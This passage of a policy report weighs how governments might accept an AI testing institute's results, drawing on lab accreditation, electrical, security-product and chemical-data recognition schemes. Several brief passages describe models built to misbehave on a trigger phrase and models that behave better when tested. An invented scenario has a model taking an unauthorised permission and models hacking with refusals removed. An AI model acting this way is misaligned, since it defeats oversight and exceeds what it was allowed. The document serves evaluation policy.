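| OECD system for chemicals | Not as a full participant | Safety test data | The judgement of whether a chemical is safe enough |

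Accreditation is a formal finding by an authorised body that a laboratory is competent to carry out specific tests. Accreditors judge laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff competence, impartiality, the validity of methods and the uncertainty of results, among other things. Accreditors also evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to accept results from laboratories the others have accredited.

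The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran this arrangement until the end of 2025. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a non-profit registered in New Zealand, took over on 1 January and merged it with a similar arrangement for certification. Existing accreditations remain valid, but a government that now writes the arrangement into a law or contract should use the new name.

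The arrangement includes countries that trust each other very little. China's national accreditor and two American ones, A2LA and NVLAP, all signed for testing on 2 November 2000, according to ILAC's list of signatories. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel are also on the list. NVLAP is part of NIST, the American AI centre's parent agency. Singapore's accreditor is a full member of the new body, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC Maintains Full Recognition Following Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch*. Accreditors in China and the United States would therefore already recognise an accreditation that the institute earned in Singapore.

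Regulators are not parties to this agreement and can be more selective. The *List of Recognized Accreditation Bodies for Non-MRA Countries* from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, names A2LA and another American accreditor as bodies that may assess laboratories in China. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to stop recognising test laboratories controlled by companies or governments it considers a security risk, even if they are competent.

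Electrical products have a more direct system, run by IECEE, the International Electrotechnical Commission's conformity assessment body. A manufacturer has a product such as a kettle tested once, and a national certification body issues a test certificate. The manufacturer can then use that certificate to get safety marks from certifiers in other countries without repeating the tests. The United States joined in 1992. By 2001 the scheme was issuing 24,259 certificates a year, according to *IECEE CB Scheme*, from the American electrical manufacturers' association NEMA. China's certifier, CQC, can issue certificates under more than 1,500 standards and can convert a foreign certificate into a Chinese one, according to its *IECEE-CB Certification*.

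Countries in the scheme can vary the international standards, but they have to declare each variation, and a manufacturer may need extra tests for it. According to the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, experts from other members audit new certifiers and laboratories on site. Acceptance is still not automatic. IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) describes the certificate as a route into foreign markets where regulators, retailers and buyers accept it.

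The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) covers security products such as firewalls and smart cards, so it resembles AI testing more closely than the certification of kettles does. Governments run or supervise the certifiers, and the American one belongs to the Department of Defense. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 31 countries, and its *News and Events* adds five that joined by August 2025. China is not among the 36. Of the possible hosts for the institute, Singapore and South Korea issue certificates, Britain accepts certificates but does not issue them, and Switzerland is not a member.

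Members accept each other's certificates only within limits. Each certificate has a level that reflects how thoroughly the testers examined the product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, a certificate at level 3 or above generally counts only as level 2 abroad. The main exception is for products tested against a specification written by an international technical group, whose certificates members accept up to level 4. Members can also decline to rely on a foreign certificate for systems that handle classified information.

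Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. Its cyber security agency said demand was limited and evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security. Recognition can also become harder when a member's law changes. A new European scheme barred the EU's national certification bodies from issuing Common Criteria certificates after 27 February 2026 and moved the work to private certifiers, according to FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency. The arrangement was designed for government certifiers, so its members had to create a procedure for private ones.

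Chemical testing is the clearest example of governments accepting each other's data while making their own decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) explains that if a laboratory in one member country tests a pesticide for toxicity using the OECD's test guidelines and laboratory rules, the other members must accept the data. Each government still decides whether to allow the pesticide. The system covers 38 members and seven other countries, including Singapore. The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* estimates that it saves around €410 million a year.

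Governments inspect the laboratories, and the OECD evaluates the inspection programmes. A country outside the OECD starts as a provisional participant. It has to accept other countries' data while it sets up its own inspection programme, but OECD members need not accept its data until the programme passes evaluation. *China in Talks to Join the OECD System*, an undated JD Supra article, reported that China was discussing entry. China is not one of the seven full participants from outside the OECD.

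### Whether AI tests meet the same conditions

These systems work best when the test methods change slowly. A flammability test will still be useful on next year's kettles, but a hacking test loses its value once every new model passes it. AI tests may also not measure the right thing. Scholefield and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. The International Network has since agreed guidance for some tests, but not for the agent tests that the institute's first standard needs.

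The institute could at least change its methods on a timetable. It could number each version of a test, keep it fixed for a year and run the old and new versions on the same models before switching. Regulators would then know whether a lower score meant a weaker model or a harder test.

The institute could realistically gain accreditation, because ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use a method it has developed itself if it shows that the method suits its purpose. An accreditor could approve the institute to measure "success rate on simulated network, version 2", though it would first have to find assessors who understand AI agents. Accreditation would assure other governments that the institute runs that test competently, but not that the simulated network resembles a real bank's.

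Proficiency tests are how laboratories show that they get the right answer. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. ILAC's members had accredited more than 810 organisers of such tests by 2024, according to ILAC's *Facts & Figures*. A common score is

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* the reference value and *σ* the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A result with *z* between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is not. Results in between call for a closer look.

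For AI, the sample could be a small open-weight model that an organiser has trained to misbehave at a known rate, say in 40% of runs that contain a certain phrase. If *σ* is 4 percentage points, an institute that reports 37% has a *z* of −0.75 and passes, while one that reports 51% has a *z* of 2.75 and should check its set-up. The organiser would need to do enough runs to establish the 40% rate, and to include some harder samples in which testers don't know what to look for.

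OECD's *Examples of mutual recognition agreements hosted by international organisations* describes how national measurement institutes compare their measurements of physical standards, review one another's capabilities and publish how closely they agree. Testers in both home states could make a similar comparison using a small, harmless model, which would be easier than getting them to share a frontier model. The Network's joint exercises have come closest to this so far, but they had no reference answer and no Chinese participant.

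Recognition also depends on the product staying the same after it is tested. A published model file does, but a closed model on a company's servers may change. The same problem arises under Common Criteria with security products that run as online services. A technical group published guidance on evaluating them in February 2024 and revised it a year later. Common Criteria certificates stay on the main list for five years, much longer than a result for a closed model is likely to remain useful.

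Low national-security stakes may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. China and the United States both accept foreign tests of kettles, but they do not share a system for security products. Other factors can also keep a country out, as chemical safety shows, so four cases cannot establish a rule. Still, they suggest a difficulty for the institute, because each government may be least willing to rely on a foreign laboratory for cyber attack and loss of control, the risks that both sides' documents name.

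The institute could therefore start by asking other governments to accept less sensitive results, such as how often a model invents an allergy when it summarises a patient's record. This is closer to product safety than to cybersecurity. Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious reason to keep the error rate secret, and the health ministry needs it. If the two governments' laboratories agreed on such results for a year or two, the governments would have some evidence to go on when the institute asked them to accept a cybersecurity score.

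### What the EU AI Act says about foreign assessors

The EU AI Act lets some foreign bodies do the work of European assessors, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a medical device. EU countries approve assessors, called notified bodies, to check some of these systems before they are sold. Under Article 39, a body outside the EU can do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Even if the Singapore institute were competent to do this work, its government would have to negotiate such an agreement.

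This route does not cover general-purpose models, because the part of the Act that governs them has no notified bodies and no certificate for a foreign body to issue. But under the code of practice, many developers of models with systemic risk should use independent outside evaluators, who are judged on expertise and security rather than nationality. A developer could choose the institute as its outside evaluator and include the findings in the documents it sends to the European Commission.

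A company might build a diagnostic tool on an American model and sell it to European hospitals as part of a medical device. A notified body would assess the tool for that use. The institute's report on the underlying model might help the company explain its choice of model, but it would not replace the assessment.

Most other governments require even less testing that a foreign result could replace. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped were in binding law. About four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. In these countries, the most likely users of a test report are existing hospital and bank regulators, who have power over a model's buyers even if they have none over its developer.

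### One report in three capitals

Suppose the institute publishes a report on two models already on sale. The American closed model breaks into the simulated network in 45% of attempts with its filters off and 2% with them on. The Chinese open-weight model manages 30% with its refusals removed, and in 3 of 200 other runs it took a permission that nobody had given it. The institute is accredited for the cyber test. It sends the report to the EU AI Office, the American centre and China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. (All the results are invented.)

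The AI Office could use the report most directly. It could ask either developer to explain the findings if its model is on the European market. The office's panel of independent scientists could also treat the findings as grounds for a formal alert about systemic risk. If the developers' answers did not settle the matter, the Commission could run its own evaluation. It could repeat the test of the Chinese model using the published model file, and use its legal powers to demand access to the American model.

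But the AI Office could not treat the report as proof that either model complies with the Act, and it might hesitate to base a fine on it. A developer challenging the fine in court would ask for the logs, which the institute's contract may keep confidential. The developer could also point out that European customers get different filters from those the institute tested in Singapore. European officials might decide that it is safer to repeat the tests than to defend the institute's results.

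The American centre could read the report, rerun the Chinese test and ask the American developer about the 2%. Singapore and the United States both belong to the International Network, so their testers could compare methods without a new treaty. But in early December 2026 no federal rule required a general-purpose model to pass a safety test before sale, so there was no required American test that a Singaporean one could replace. The compulsory review in November's bill might not change this, since the National Security Agency would run it and seems unlikely to accept a foreign laboratory's results.

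The centre also has reasons not to endorse the report. Doing so could encourage the kind of foreign regulation that the centre is meant to guard against, and it might distrust an institute that employs Chinese testers. It might instead cite the Chinese model's 30% as a warning and leave out the American model's 45%. The institute could not prevent selective quotation, but it could print both figures in the same table and publicly correct misleading quotations.

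The regulator in Beijing mainly tests models for content, and no published rule allows a foreign report to replace any part of that test. After reading the report, the regulator could still ask the Chinese developer about the three unauthorised permissions. The officials drafting China's mandatory standard for AI agents could also borrow the institute's tasks, and doing so might influence Chinese practice more than formally recognising one report would.

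China's accreditor has agreed to accept the work of laboratories that its Singaporean counterpart accredits. Chinese officials would therefore find it awkward to call the institute incompetent, though they could easily call its test irrelevant or object that Singapore belongs to Pax Silica. Chinese regulators would have little use for the half of the report about the American model, because that model is not on sale in China, but the security ministry might read it as a warning about attacks.

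The Chinese developer faces a more unusual risk, which is that it might lose its overseas users because of a good score abroad. If the institute ranked the developer's next model among the best at hacking, officials could call the model world-leading under the draft export rules and require a licence for its release. The developer could respond by refusing to cooperate with the institute.

All three governments could use the report as information, and none had a rule in early December 2026 that gave it a higher status.

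### Starting with test data

Accepting one another's test data is the most ambitious form of recognition that seems practical for AI in the next few years. The United States and China would have to agree on how to measure break-ins, but each could still decide for itself how many are too many and how to respond to a given score.

Sharing data would also reduce one danger of testing. If ten governments each want to test a closed model before release, the developer has to open ten accounts with the filters off, and a thief needs to break into only one of them. If the governments shared the results of one careful test, the developer would have fewer accounts to guard. Developers may therefore prefer shared testing, much as chemical companies would rather pay for one toxicity study than ten.

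A short first agreement could commit members to accepting a result for use in their own assessments if an accredited laboratory had produced it with a listed version of a test and had recently passed a proficiency test. The laboratory would supply the settings, the scores and enough of the logs for another member to regrade a sample. A government could repeat the test if it gave a written reason. The OECD requires newcomers to accept other countries' data before anyone accepts theirs. That rule would probably deter both the American and Chinese governments, so the obligations should start for everyone on the same day.

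A survey of 24 countries by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most were fairly well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Many of the governments that would gain most from shared data may have no staff who can read a test log. Unless the institute trained some of their staff, these governments would in practice have to accept the reported results on trust.

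The strongest objection to sharing data is that it could make governments feel safer without making them safer. The British institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet "act as a 'certification' function", as Scholefield and colleagues note. An accredited laboratory's 2% looks like a measurement of safety, and a minister may read it as one despite a disclaimer in the report. AI models, unlike chemicals, can also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

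Sharing results also spreads mistakes. Suppose each test has a 70% chance of revealing a certain danger. If five governments tested separately and their errors were unrelated, all five would miss it about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5). If they all relied on one test, they would miss it 30% of the time. The real difference would be smaller, since testers tend to use similar methods and make similar mistakes, and most of the governments concerned would otherwise have run no test at all. But avoiding duplicate work would not justify an agreement that discouraged the few capable institutes from testing the same model.

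The agreement should keep some duplication, such as by having a second institute repeat one test in five, chosen at random. It should also treat alarming and reassuring results differently. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This makes sense for easy tests, such as biology questions, because answering them is much easier than making a weapon. Nearly the opposite is true for a test that involves a realistic break-in, where success is a more reliable result than failure.

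Governments could therefore agree to accept a demonstrated break-in without repeating it, once a partner had checked the logs, and to treat a failure to break in as information only. The neighbouring bank regulator would act on the Chinese model's 30% straight away. Before relying on the American model's 2%, it would ask how long the testers had tried to get past the filters and whether its own banks would get the same filters.
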